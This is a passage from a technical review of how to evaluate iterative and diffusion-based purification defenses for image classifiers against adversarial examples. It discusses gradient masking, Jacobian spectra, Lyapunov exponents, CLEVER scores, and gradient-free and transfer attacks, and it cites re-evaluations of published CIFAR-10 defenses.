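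The two figures also come from different purifiers. Liu and Wei attacked a DDPM version, for which Du and colleagues measured 40–42% accuracy in single runs. Liu and Wei's averaged attack without knowledge of the noise left accuracy at 59.3%, but it used 40 steps of about a quarter of a color level, whereas Du and colleagues used 100 steps of two levels. Much of the drop from 71.9% to 23.7% therefore comes from using a weak attack when the noise was unknown. With a stronger attack, knowing the noise seems to lower accuracy by closer to 17 points than 48, although the models and test images were not identical.

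### Should the attacker know the noise?

Liu and Wei regard only the fixed-noise accuracy as real robustness and the rest as gradient masking. They argue that averaging gradients does not solve the problem, because the attack then targets the average of many runs while the test uses a single new run. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, also favor testing with known noise, which they note can be realistic if the attacker learns the seed of the random number generator. In their tests, a DDPM purifier stayed fairly robust when the attacker knew only the initial noise or only the noise added during denoising. When the attacker knew both, it lost most of its robustness and its accuracy fell to 16.8%.

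*Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes another weakness of random defenses. A deterministic defense gives the same answer every time, but with a random one an attacker can resubmit the same image until a run fails. If each run is right with probability 0.9, the chance that ten runs are all right is only about 35%.

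Lucas and colleagues also fixed DiffPure's noise and measured 67% accuracy, versus 88% with random noise. They concluded that most of the robustness came from the denoising, not the randomness. But they used DiffPure's published code, which presumably estimated gradients with the adjoint method, so both figures are probably much too high. Later results with known noise were only 17–24%, so the denoising can account for much less robustness than the 67% figure suggested.

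One argument for keeping the noise secret is that a white-box attacker, as usually defined, cannot predict random numbers, and a defender can draw them from a secure source after the image arrives. The DiffPure paper counts randomness among the method's strengths and lists its absence among the shortcomings of earlier purifiers. Liu and colleagues, despite their doubts, suggest making the attacker's gradients more variable as one way to improve these defenses. In their first experiments, this raised robustness but slightly lowered accuracy on unaltered images.

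Du and colleagues take a position between the two by defining the defense as the average prediction over all possible noise draws. This average is a deterministic function, which they approximate with 50 runs. Their definition largely answers the objection that averaged gradients target the wrong function, because the attack and the test now both use the average. An attacker also gains little by resubmitting an image, since the average hardly changes. Each image requires 50 times as much computation.

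For a defense that averages many runs with secret noise, the 35–43% under exact gradients is the more relevant estimate. If an attacker can learn or replay the noise, the figure near 20% is more relevant. Not everything above that figure is masking, because a perturbation that works for only one unpredictable draw is of little use to an attacker. But fixed noise is clearly the right choice for measuring contraction, since fresh noise would swamp the effect of the perturbation.

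### Purifiers without randomness

*PurSAMERE* (Hoang, Krumscheid and colleagues, 2026) avoids the dispute by using a deterministic purifier. It searches near the input for an image that a denoising model reconstructs well after small amounts of noise are added. The search takes 232 steps and uses the same random numbers every time. It moves images toward peaks of the estimated density and keeps them within a Euclidean radius of 2 to 3 around the input. With the largest radius, the defense had 85.68% accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images and 69.08% at 8/255 against an attacker who knew all the random numbers.

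That would be far above the 23.7% for DDPM, but the attack was BPDA with the identity. In single runs, this attack left DiffPure with 80% accuracy, while exact gradients left it with 44%. For the energy-based purifier, the figures were 44% and 8%. Running BPDA for 200 steps instead of 20 lowered PurSAMERE's accuracy only to 67.9% on a subset of the images, but more steps cannot correct a poor gradient direction. Removing the randomness makes a test easier to interpret only if the attack also uses a good gradient.

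Hoang and colleagues chose BPDA because the purifier's iterative search and its clipping of values to an allowed range make it hard to differentiate. But the energy-based purifier also follows a gradient at every step, and Du and colleagues differentiated through 1,500 such steps. *TARO* (2026) argues that a proper attack on such purifiers must include the second derivatives of the function that the search minimizes. Software can drop these terms if it computes the search direction with default settings, and the attack then runs without an error but follows an incomplete gradient.

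A search that ends at density peaks could also form separate basins, where even the complete gradient may be tiny. PurSAMERE is therefore a better candidate than DiffPure for a truly vanishing gradient. Its compression rate would be easy to measure, but even a very low rate would not rule out a basin edge close enough for an attacker to reach.

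## What Jacobian spectra and gradient norms can show

A loop's derivatives largely show which changes to an image the loop removes. They also show how far the image lies from the decision boundary, but only if the loop behaves in much the same way across the whole range of an attack. A low compression rate does not show which changes are removed or how far away the boundary is.

### Gradient norm against loop count

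The simplest measurement is the norm of the input gradient, plotted on a log scale against the loop count K. The gradient should be that of the logit margin, since cross-entropy can saturate, and if the loop is random, every run should use the same noise. Rescaling the gradient during backpropagation and summing the logarithms of the scale factors extends the curve below the smallest number the computer can store. Averaging the log norms over images is better than averaging the norms, because a few images with large gradients can dominate the latter.

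On a log scale, a constant contraction factor q makes the gradient norm fall in a straight line. With q = 0.9, the gradient shrinks tenfold about every 22 steps. Partial projection onto a surface, Gaussian denoising and input injection produce curves that level off, while the curve for the smooth approximation of JPEG falls more and more steeply. In the tanh(3x) loop, the curve rises for two steps and then settles into a fall by a factor of about 33 per step. A chaotic loop gives a rising line.

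The curve shows the combined effect of the loop and the classifier behind it, so it helps to plot the classifier's gradient norm ‖g‖ separately. If ‖g‖ rises as the loop's factor falls, the classifier is amplifying what the loop has shrunk.

### Singular values of the whole loop

An input gradient describes only one direction at the loop's output, the direction of g. Singular values cover all directions. Let M be the Jacobian of the whole loop, the product of the Jacobians of its K steps. On CIFAR-10, M has more than nine million entries, and computing them all takes 3,072 backward passes. Power iteration finds the largest singular value without ever forming the matrix. It starts from a random direction v of length 1 and repeats two operations:

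1. Push v forward through the loop's derivative to get u = Mv, and record the length of u.
2. Pull u back through the loop to get Mᵀu, and rescale the result to length 1. This is the new v.

The recorded length approaches the largest singular value, and v approaches the change to the image that the loop shrinks least. For the two-pixel map with singular values 0.8 and 0.2, starting with a change to only the first pixel gives recorded lengths of 0.583, 0.799 and 0.800 in the first three rounds. The method converges quickly here because each round shrinks the opposed part of v by a factor of 16 relative to the shared part.

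*Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations* (2017) used this method to build single perturbations that fool a network on many images. In *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*, Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019) point out that PGD is closely related to power iteration, since it also alternates forward and backward passes. On CIFAR-10, they found that adversarial perturbations align strongly with the leading singular vectors and less with the later ones. If the attacker's limit applies to each color value, the second operation takes the sign of Mᵀu instead of rescaling it. This version may miss the true maximum, which is NP-hard to compute when one measures the output change by its Euclidean length.

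Comparing the largest singular value with the compression rate shows whether a loop contracts everywhere or only toward a surface, because for tiny random perturbations the compression rate is roughly the root mean square of all the singular values. The largest singular value alone does not show this. A projection onto 100 of 3,072 dimensions has a largest singular value of 1 and a compression rate of 0.18, while a loop that shrinks every perturbation to 18% of its size has 0.18 for both. Liu and Wei's diffusion purifier has a compression rate of 0.231, but its largest singular value may be much higher.

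When many singular values are nearly equal, as in a projection, power iteration returns an arbitrary mixture of their directions. Running it on several perpendicular directions at once recovers the space they span. Showing that these directions lie along the set of natural images still requires a separate check, such as looking at how they change an image.

### Exponents instead of singular values

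Finite-time Lyapunov exponents express the same spectrum as rates. Panahi, Nazerian and Pezeshki (2026), in *Dynamics to decision*, define them for classifiers as

λᵢ = (1/K) · ln σᵢ

where σᵢ is the i-th singular value of M. A negative exponent means contraction and a positive one expansion. A factor of 0.9 per step corresponds to an exponent of −0.105.

Dividing by K makes loops of different lengths comparable, but it hides the total effect. If the largest singular value levels off at 0.71, the exponent is −0.034 after ten steps and −0.00034 after a thousand, although the loop passes on up to 71% of a small change in both cases. *Chaos Theory and Adversarial Robustness* (Kent, 2022) measured how much adversarial changes grow in ordinary image classifiers. They grew by a factor of about 781 in a network with 18 layers and 847 in one with 152, which gives logarithmic growth rates of 0.37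 and 0.04 per layer. Kent considers the total factor more relevant to attackers and defenders than the rate per layer. But these factors compare average changes per entry, so they are not singular values in the Euclidean sense.

### The leading direction and the decision boundary

An attacker cares whether the changes that survive the loop also alter the label. To test this, one can search the line between an image and any adversarial example for a point on the decision boundary. The gradient of the margin at that point is perpendicular to the boundary. One can then compute the cosine similarity between this gradient and the leading singular vector v at the original image. Two random directions in 3,072 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02 in absolute value, so even 0.2 is a clear sign of alignment.

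A high similarity means that the loop preserves a change that leads toward the boundary. A low similarity may mean that the loop suppresses harmful changes more than harmless ones, or that its derivative at the image is unrelated to its behavior farther away. The second explanation applies to the earlier example that applies the tanh loop to x and halves y. After 20 steps, the singular values are about 10⁻⁶ for y and 10⁻²⁵ for x, so v points along y, but the boundary's normal points almost exactly along x.

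In *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, Gomes (2022) tested a related measure on 25 CIFAR-10 networks without loops. The measure compares the margin's gradient at the image with its gradient at a nearby boundary point. Of the measures Gomes tried, it was the worst at detecting gradient masking. One network scored 0.79 although AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 0%, and an adversarially trained network scored only slightly higher, at 0.85. The boundary points came from an attack that follows the network's own gradients, which may have contributed to the poor result.

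### Why a small gradient decides nothing

Suppose a classifier decides by the sign of the score 3x₁ + 4x₂, and a loop halves both pixel values K times beforehand. For the image (0.1, 0.05), the score serves as the margin:

| Loop count K | Margin | Gradient norm | Distance to the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 5 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 0.00049 | 0.0049 | 0.1 |
| 50 | 4.4 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 4.4 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.1 |

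The loop multiplies every score by the same positive number, so it changes no labels and does not affect the classifier's robustness, even though the logarithmic plot would show a perfect vanishing gradient. A loop that doubled the values would make the gradient explode, also without changing the labels or the robustness.

Kuehn and Wöhrer (2026) found something very similar in *Tracking Finite-Time Lyapunov Exponents to Robustify Neural ODEs*, where they trained neural ODEs to separate two crescent-shaped groups of points in the plane. When they penalized large exponents over the whole run, the exponents fell by about the same amount almost everywhere. The classification stayed almost identical because the final linear layer compensated.

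They had more success with a penalty on only the first fifth of the run. This widened the band of uncertain predictions around the boundary, and they report better adversarial robustness. But a wider band does not by itself move the boundary, so an attacker may need the same perturbation as before and just get a less confident wrong answer.

*Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization* (2018) argues that lowering the Jacobian's Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, makes a network more robust to small input changes. Adversarial training also lowered this norm, although it does not target it directly. The argument is sound if the margin stays about the same and the Jacobian changes little over the inputs the attacker can reach.

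In Gomes's results, three networks had average gradient norms between 0.020 and 0.025, but their robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 was 10%, 27.5% and 39%. Ranking networks by this norm can also put them in the wrong order. On its training images, an undefended network had an average gradient norm of 0.0001 and a robust accuracy of 0%, while a network trained on single-step adversarial examples had a gradient 39 times larger and a robust accuracy of 62.5%. These were gradients of the cross-entropy loss, which had probably saturated on images that the undefended network classified very confidently.

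Gomes treats a large gradient norm as the sign of masking, because the masked networks in these tests had steep, irregular loss surfaces. A loop with vanishing input gradients has a small norm, so no single threshold can detect both.

### Margin divided by gradient norm

Dividing the margin m by the norm of its gradient removes the effect of scale:

estimated distance = m / ‖∇ₓm‖

With more than two classes, one computes this for every wrong class and takes the smallest result. If the attacker's limit applies to each color value separately, the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries replaces its Euclidean length. The estimate is exact if the margin is linear all the way to the boundary. For the halving loop, it gives the correct value of 0.1 however many times the loop runs.

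For the tanh loop started at 0.05, the true distance to the boundary is 0.05 at every loop count, but the estimate changes drastically:

| Loop count K | Estimated distance |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.051 |
| 2 | 0.058 |
| 3 | 0.14 |
| 4 | 2.3 |
| 5 | 72 |
| 20 | 4 × 10²⁴ |

The estimate is close for two steps but useless after four, so its growth with K is more informative than its value at the final loop count. In the earlier example of a loop that contracts toward the line x₂ = 0, the estimate rises from 0.0995 to 1.00 and levels off, because the boundary really moves away and then stays there. In the tanh loop, the estimate grows without limit. Two CIFAR-10 images are at most 55.4 apart, so any estimate above that must be wrong. An estimate of 2.3 is 46 times too large, but it would look plausible for a good defense.

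### Predicted and actual changes

The earlier finite-difference check exposes this failure if its step is as long as an attack's perturbation, because it then compares the change in the margin that the derivative predicts over that distance with the actual change.

Roth and colleagues made this comparison for ordinary networks, using perturbations of increasing length in random and adversarial directions. The output of an adversarially trained network stayed close to the linear prediction up to the perturbation size used in training, while the output of a normally trained network deviated much more. They also found that the largest singular value rose near the image in the normally trained network but stayed low in the adversarially trained one. In a loop with basins, this value would jump by many orders of magnitude at the edge of a basin.

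Kent's growth factor allows a similar check without derivatives. In ordinary networks, it stayed fairly stable when the perturbation size changed by a factor of 1,000. In the tanh loop, it would rise from about 10⁻²⁵ for tiny perturbations to about 33 for a perturbation of −0.06.

Gomes turned the comparison into a number, the linearization error, which is the gap between the predicted and actual score divided by the size of the actual score. Here are five of the networks at 8/255:

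| Training | Gradient norm | Linearization error | Accuracy, single-step attack | Accuracy, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD examples | 0.020 | 0.43 | 35.0% | 27.5% |
| Feature Scatter, a published defense | 0.021 | 2.01 | 71.5% | 39.0% |
| Jacobian penalty | 0.025 | 0.49 | 18.5% | 10.0% |
| Ordinary | 0.068 | 3.85 | 43.0% | 0% |
| Large single-step examples | 0.742 | 11.28 | 77.0% | 0% |

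The first two networks have nearly the same gradient norm, but the linearization error is almost five times larger for Feature Scatter. Feature Scatter also lost 32.5 points between the weak attack and the strong one, compared with 7.5 for the other network, so its gradients were partly masked. It was still the more robust of the two. The network with the Jacobian penalty had a small error and little robustness. The linearization error therefore indicates how far to trust the gradient, but it doesn't measure robustness.

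A useful test needs perturbations that don't come from attacking through the loop, such as those from attacks on the classifier without it. Gomes prefers to measure the similarity between the perturbations of a single-step attack and PGD, and between successive PGD perturbations. Low values indicate that the attack keeps having to correct its direction, but a loop can also send an attack steadily in the wrong direction. In the earlier example, where the pixels are mixtures of x and y, every PGD step changes only y, so both similarities are 1. The derivative also correctly predicts the tiny effect of changing y, so these perturbations don't reveal the problem.

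A large discrepancy does not prove vulnerability either. Roth and colleagues describe the ideal robust classifier as nearly constant within each class, with sharp transitions between classes. Like the tanh loop, such a classifier has tiny gradients at natural images and very large ones at the boundary. It is robust because the attacker's perturbations are too small to reach the transitions.

### Sampling many gradients

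Measuring gradients at many points around the image should make it harder to miss a steep region. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) used this idea for the CLEVER score, which they proposed in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. The score is the margin divided by an estimate of the steepest slope within a radius R of the image, capped at R. For each image and wrong class, they computed gradients at 500 batches of 1,024 random points, with R = 5. They then fitted a distribution with a finite upper limit to the largest gradient norms from each batch, and used that limit as the estimate of the steepest slope, or local Lipschitz constant. If this estimate were exact, the score would be a lower bound on the distance to the boundary, like a certified radius.

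A true lower bound can't exceed the length of a perturbation that fools the network. For Inception-v3, a classifier for ImageNet photographs, the CLEVER score exceeded the length of such a perturbation on up to 25% of the images, though usually by a small amount. For two other ImageNet classifiers, it did so on at most 4%.

The results for handwritten digits include a worse case. When Weng and colleagues replaced a network's activations with ones that stop rising above a cap, the average score against the least likely class rose from 1.26 to 3.31, while the perturbation that an attack needed stayed at about 2.4. They count higher scores as evidence that a defense works, but this increase came with no visible gain. The score may have risen because the new activations have zero slope above the cap.

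When CLEVER was new, Goodfellow (2018) had already warned of this kind of error in general terms in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*. He imagines a vulnerable network that first rounds its input to 255 levels. The network's gradient is zero almost everywhere, so random samples make it look constant and perfectly robust. CLEVER is meant only for functions with a finite Lipschitz constant, so Goodfellow replaces the jumps with steep ramps. If the ramps are narrow enough, random samples will still miss them. The computer's own rounding of numbers can have the same effect, and CLEVER gives no warning when this happens.

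The edge between the tanh loop's basins is such a ramp. It is only about 2 × 10⁻⁷ wide after 20 steps, and it involves no rounding. With R = 5, the chance that at least one of the 512,000 samples lands there is about 1%, so CLEVER would almost always return its cap of 5, which is a hundred times the true distance.

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *On Extensions of CLEVER*, replied that they use the scores before softmax, which avoids softmax saturation, and that sampling away from the image helps escape local masking. For steps without a useful derivative, they added BPDA, treating each such step as the identity when computing gradients. On an ImageNet classifier, the average CLEVER score against the runner-up class was 0.142 without preprocessing, 0.102 with coarser color levels and 0.115 with JPEG, so masking no longer inflated the score.

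Weng and colleagues maintain that CLEVER gives a reasonable score unless backpropagation fails. This addresses the rounding example but not the ramps. In the tanh loop, backpropagation works correctly, but the samples still miss the steep region.

BPDA also changes what the score measures, because the gradient then comes only from the classifier behind the purifier. In the example with the line x₂ = 0, the score would be 0.0995 with or without the loop, although the loop moves the boundary to a distance of 1.00. The modified score would therefore leave out real protection that a purifier provides. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) nevertheless still presents CLEVER as a textbook way to estimate local Lipschitz constants.

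### Do large exponents mark the boundary?

In *Finite-time Lyapunov exponents of deep neural networks*, Storm, Linander and colleagues (2023) studied networks that classify points in the plane. They found that the largest exponent peaked in ridges along the boundary between the two classes, and that these ridges grew sharper with depth. They describe the regions on either side as basins of attraction. If the largest exponent always peaked at the decision boundary, a map of exponents would show how close the boundary is.

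They found a similar pattern for handwritten digits in a network with 16 narrow layers. The exponents were very small or negative at the center of each digit's cluster, and the network misclassified images with larger exponents more often. Along the path of an attack that turned a 9 into a 4, the exponent was small at first, rose near the boundary and fell again on the other side, so measuring it only at the original 9 would have suggested that the image was safe from attack.

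But the ridges disappeared in wide networks, whose largest singular value hardly depends on the input. Such a network can separate the classes in its final layer without stretching the space between them. Kuehn and Wöhrer also found ridges that followed the boundary in their neural ODEs, but in one example the ridges and the boundary did not fully overlap. They explain that the exponents leave out the final linear layer, which the predictions include.

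Panahi and colleagues prove that the location of the peak depends on the training loss and on where in the network one measures. Their simplest case has two equally common classes, each Gaussian with the same variance around its own center. Let r be the signed distance to the boundary and α the distance between the centers divided by the variance. The table gives the result of ideal training and, in the last column, the margin-to-gradient estimate that follows.

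| Output | Value | Sensitivity | Estimated distance for r > 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 1/(1 + e^(−αr)) | Peaks at the boundary | sinh(αr)/α |
| Score trained with squared error | tanh(αr/2) | Peaks at the boundary | sinh(αr)/α |
| Score trained with cross-entropy | αr | Constant everywhere | r |

All three outputs define the same boundary. The estimate is exact for the score trained with cross-entropy. For the other two, it is about 15 times too large at αr = 5 and about 1,100 times too large at αr = 10. This is a good reason to compute margins and gradients from scores rather than probabilities. It is also relevant to the earlier experiments, because Storm and colleagues, like Kuehn and Wöhrer, used squared error for their tasks in the plane. However, the theorem doesn't cover their measurements directly, since they measured hidden states.

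With three classes whose centers are equally far apart, the probability's sensitivity can have a local minimum at the boundary between two of them. This happens where the two tied classes each have a probability below about 0.379, so that the third is nearly as likely. The leading singular vector still points straight across the boundary there, so its direction doesn't show that sensitivity peaks at the boundary.

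The link is weaker still inside the network. Panahi and colleagues construct a classifier with two hidden values that uses only one of them for its decision. At the decision boundary, the hidden state stretches small changes by a factor of 1.01, and nearly all of this affects the decision. At a distance of 1 from the boundary, the factor rises to 2.04, but the part that affects the decision is only 0.42. The final state of a looping defense is also a hidden state, so the loop's spectrum alone can show strong sensitivity that the classifier ignores. Evaluations should therefore measure the loop both with and without the classifier.

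Training can also move the peaks without changing the decisions much. On another task with two crescents, 19.2% of test points had higher hidden sensitivity than their nearest boundary points. After additional training with penalties designed to concentrate sensitivity at the boundary, the share fell to 0.12%, and accuracy was nearly unchanged.

Large exponents mark edges more reliably in a loop with separate basins, because the map has to stretch distances somewhere between the basins. But they mark every edge, including those between basins with the same label, which an attacker gains nothing by crossing.

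### Reading the measurements together

| Pattern as the loop count grows | Other measurements to expect | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| All singular values decay at about the same rate | Largest singular value close to the compression rate; margin shrinks with the gradient, or the classifier amplifies what remains | An effect of the loop on the gradient. No gain in robustness if the margin-to-gradient ratio stays flat and predicted changes match actual ones |
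| Only off-manifold singular values decay | Largest singular value far above the compression rate; ratio rises and levels off; predictions hold at attack size | Real protection against off-manifold changes, unless the classifier amplifies them again. On-manifold attacks remain possible |
| All singular values decay inside basins, with sharp jumps between them | Ratio grows without limit; CLEVER often returns its cap; predictions fail for perturbations that cross an edge | Neither robustness nor vulnerability. The distance to the nearest basin with another label decides |
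| Singular values explode or vary wildly between nearby images | Positive exponents; predictions fail even for small perturbations; 32-bit and 64-bit runs diverge | Gradients of single runs are a poor guide for attacks. Their failure is no evidence of robustness |

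## Checks that do not rely on the defense's own gradient

A loop with separate end points can have tiny singular values at every natural image, whether the nearest basin with a wrong label is close or far away. Finding out whether it is close requires attacks that search the area around the image, and some way to check that those attacks work.

### Five warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list five symptoms of masking that appear in ordinary attack results and would be very surprising if the attacks were searching properly.

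One sign of vanishing gradients is that one-step attacks beat iterative ones. PGD, an iterative attack, can reach the same image as the fast gradient sign method by repeating its first step, and it can also correct its direction, so it should do at least as well. With a contractive loop, the gradient may be nonzero at the original image but round to zero a short distance away. PGD then stops after moving 2/255, while the one-step attack has already moved the full 8/255. If the gradient is zero from the start, both attacks return the original image, so this sign does not appear.

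Black-box attacks can beat gradient-based white-box attacks when the product of Jacobians has vanished, because they only run the loop forward and never form that product. A white-box attacker can also run any black-box attack, so extra knowledge should never make an attacker weaker.

One check is whether an attack succeeds with unlimited perturbations. It always should, because the attacker can replace the whole image, but PGD with a zero gradient returns the original image whatever the limit. A limit of 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, is enough to turn every image the same uniform gray, so with ten equally common classes robust accuracy cannot exceed 10%. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), discuss a defense with a reported accuracy of nearly 40% at this limit. Their attack reduced its accuracy to 5% at a limit of 0.031. A loop that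 contracts all images to one end point is an exception to the rule that unlimited attacks succeed, because its accuracy is 10% with or without an attack.

If sampling 100,000 or more random points within the limit turns up adversarial examples that a gradient attack missed, a boundary is nearby and the gradient did not lead there, as can happen near the edge of a basin. In high dimensions, however, random search usually fails even when a boundary is close. Suppose the boundary is flat, lies at a Euclidean distance of 0.1 from a CIFAR-10 image, and depends equally on all color values. With a limit of 8/255 per value, the best perturbation moves the image 1.74 toward the boundary, but a uniformly random one crosses it only about once in 60 million tries. Changing every value by the full 8/255 with a random sign crosses the boundary about once in 1,400 tries, but only once in ten billion if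 the distance is 0.2.

A larger perturbation limit allows every perturbation that a smaller one does, so a much larger limit should make an attack much more successful. If a loop's gradient is zero, though, raising the limit does not help an attack that uses that gradient, and the graph of accuracy against perturbation size is a horizontal line.

Athalye and colleagues caution that these signs may not cover every case of masking.

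### Attacks that only run the loop forward

*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) introduced Square, the gradient-free search in AutoAttack. Square starts with random vertical stripes, then repeatedly picks a random square in the image, shifts each color channel inside it to the upper or lower limit, and keeps the change only if the logit margin falls. On three undefended ImageNet classifiers, successful attacks took an average of 31 to 197 runs of the network. Square also works in some cases where gradient masking makes PGD fail. At a Euclidean perturbation length of 2.5, one digit classifier trained against a different kind of perturbation kept 69.2% accuracy under PGD, 36.0% under PGD with 100 random restarts, and 2.4% under Square.

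*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) calculates how much an attack gains by keeping only the steps that improve it. In the example, an attacker may change 20 of an image's 1,024 pixels, and changing any ten of the 50 helpful pixels is enough to succeed. If the gradient carries no information, an attack that accepts every step succeeds at most about once in 70 million steps, while a random search that keeps only improvements needs about 300 steps. The calculation assumes that every helpful pixel lowers the margin by the same amount.

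That assumption fails inside a basin, where the scores can be flat. In the tanh(3x) loop, starting points of 0.05 and 0.06 usually give identical 32-bit outputs after about 8 steps, so Square finds almost no improvements to keep and does little better than random sampling. The gradient keeps its correct sign until it underflows at 34 steps, so for loops between about 8 and 34 steps long, PGD can find adversarial examples that Square misses.

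SPSA estimates the gradient from finite changes. It randomly moves every color value up or down by a small amount δ, measures the loss for this pattern and for its opposite, and averages the resulting slopes over many patterns. Because δ is not infinitesimal, SPSA can detect a nearby boundary that the derivative misses. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) used SPSA to reduce PixelDefend's accuracy at 8/255 from 75% to 10%. The attack targeted a variant of PixelDefend that purifies images by gradient descent instead of pixel by pixel, so the original might score somewhat differently.

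In high dimensions, SPSA needs many runs of the loop to estimate the gradient accurately. On a CIFAR-10 image with a smooth loss, averaging 100 patterns gives an estimate whose cosine similarity to the true gradient is only about 0.18. Reaching 0.7 takes about 3,000 patterns, or 6,000 runs of the whole loop, for each attack step. Tramèr and colleagues used 20,000 perturbations per gradient estimate against a defense whose outputs jump irregularly, and reduced its accuracy from 50.0% to 0.16%. SPSA also fails if δ is too small to move the image out of a flat region of the loss.

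Decision-based attacks use only the predicted label. They look for points where the label changes, then for others closer to the image. Flat scores don't affect them, because the label still changes at the edge of a basin.

*Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) describes a defense that takes two gradient steps to make the classifier more confident in the class it already favors. This flattens the loss but barely affects the decision boundary, so it hampers both PGD and Square. The defense's designers reported 79.2% robust accuracy. Under RayS, a decision-based attack, robust accuracy was 66.6% both with and without the defense.

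Decision-based attacks use only the predicted label, which carries much less information than a score, so they can easily stop too soon. RayS used 10,000 queries per image. The defense's designers had also tried decision-based attacks and measured 86.0% accuracy, close to the 88.0% on unaltered images. Croce and colleagues suspect that the designers used the attack incorrectly or ran too few steps.

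### Attacking a copy without the loop

An attacker can also remove the loop, run PGD on the remaining classifier and test the resulting images on the full defense. Without the loop, the gradient contains no long product of Jacobians. Unlike BPDA, this attack doesn't run the loop during the search.

*Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) used the same idea against a defense without a loop. The defense combines predictions from several layers of a network, using a rule that masks the gradient. On 100 CIFAR-10 images at 8/255, its accuracy was 61.8% under AutoAttack and 54.0% under a long PGD attack. Images made to attack a copy that averages the predictions instead lowered the real defense's accuracy to 32.6%. Averaging over the defense's randomness, taking more steps and changing the loss lowered it to 11.3%. The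 defense's gradients had seemed trustworthy because following them produced recognizable features of the target class.

A transfer attack fails if the loop removes the perturbation, even when the loop has adversarial examples of its own. Uesato and colleagues tested a denoising network placed in front of an ImageNet classifier. The combined system had 75% accuracy at 2/255 on images made to fool the classifier alone, but 0% when PGD differentiated through both networks.

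Software defaults can weaken transfer attacks further. By default, AutoAttack returns the unaltered image whenever it fails to fool the network it is attacking. Croce and colleagues ran AutoAttack on an adversarially trained network, tested the resulting images on the same network with a neural ODE added, and measured 60.9% accuracy. Most of these images were unaltered. When they instead transferred the images with the highest loss, whether or not those images had fooled the first network, accuracy was 52.2%, slightly below the 53.9% of the network without the ODE.

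An attack on a shortened loop can work better against the full defense than an attack that omits the loop. Croce and colleagues attacked a five-step version of a 20-step purifier, and the resulting images reduced accuracy with the full purifier to 61.1%. Images made without the purifier reduced it to 65.9%.

### Nine defenses that iterate at test time

Croce and colleagues re-tested nine such defenses on CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 8/255 unless the table gives another size. The last column shows how much longer the classifier takes per image with each defense than without it.

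| What the defense does at test time | Reported | Re-tested | Classifier alone | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs a neural ODE with stable end points | 57.76% | 52.2% | 53.9% | 2× |
| Corrects internal activations (2/255) | 34.5% | 5.6% | 0.0% | 59× |
| Raises the loss for all classes | 65.70% | 61.0% | 63.0% | 46× |
| Raises confidence in the predicted class | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8× |
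| Makes predictions agree across altered copies | 51.02% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 518× |
| Takes one step to look clean to a second network | 65.07% | 12.6% | 7.7% | 4× |
| Takes ten steps to look clean to a second network | 52.65% | 43.8% | 49.3% | 40× |
| Restores natural structure with a contrastive loss | 63.83% | 58.4% | 59.4% | 407× |
| Adds noise and follows a learned score | 69.71% | 33.7% | 0.0% | 176× |

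The 34.5% comes from Croce and colleagues' reproduction of a result that the designers reported as 50%. In the five cases where the classifier was already robust, the defense weakened it in four and improved it in none. The largest gain was 33.7 points, for the defense in the last row, but the attack on it took only ten steps, so the true gain may be smaller.

Vanishing gradients explain few of these inflated results. Most of the original tests used images made to fool the classifier alone, so they did not compute gradients through the loop. Against the defense that compares altered copies, a one-step attack was often stronger than PGD, which is one of the five warning signs. Croce and colleagues broke that defense by averaging the classifier's gradients at all the intermediate images of the purification. This accounts for the loop's path without multiplying its Jacobians.

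Tests of newer purifiers can also mislead when the attack leaves out the inner loop. *TARO* warns that such an attack may test an easier defense than the real one, and reports that differentiating the loop improperly can severely inflate robustness estimates. An evaluation therefore needs both attacks that differentiate the loop and attacks that avoid it.

### Planting a known adversarial example

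Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, test the attack instead of the defense. They change the network so that every tested image certainly has an adversarial example, then check whether the attack finds it. For each image, the procedure is:

1. Sample 999 points inside the allowed set and one at a corner of it.
2. Run all of them through the network up to its last layer.
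3. Train a new last layer that separates the corner point from the original image and the other points without error. The corner point is now an adversarial example.
4. Attack the modified network with the method from the original evaluation.

The score is the share of images for which the attack finds an adversarial example. Zimmermann and colleagues require a score of at least 0.95 and compare it with the score from random sampling to make sure the test isn't too easy. They recommend starting with a very hard version, where the new boundary lies close to the corner point, and making it easier until the attack almost always succeeds. If the attack doesn't reach this level at any setting, or if random sampling does about as well, the attack fails the test.

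The original evaluations of 11 of 13 published defenses failed. One evaluation scored only 0.04 because part of the network kept changing during the attack. After Zimmermann and colleagues fixed this and raised the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75, the score rose to 1.0 and the defense's robust accuracy fell from 60.15% to at most 1%. Zhang and colleagues found that the original attack on their defense passed only 60% of the time.

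The two evaluations that passed were also flawed. In one, the attack steered images away from the predicted class instead of the true one, which corrected some of the classifier's mistakes. The test cannot detect this flaw because its modified network makes no mistakes on the original images. In the other, an evaluation of Feature Scatter, random sampling succeeded more than 75% of the time, so the test was too easy. Passing the test is therefore necessary but not sufficient for an evaluation to be reliable, and failing it does not show that the defense is weak.

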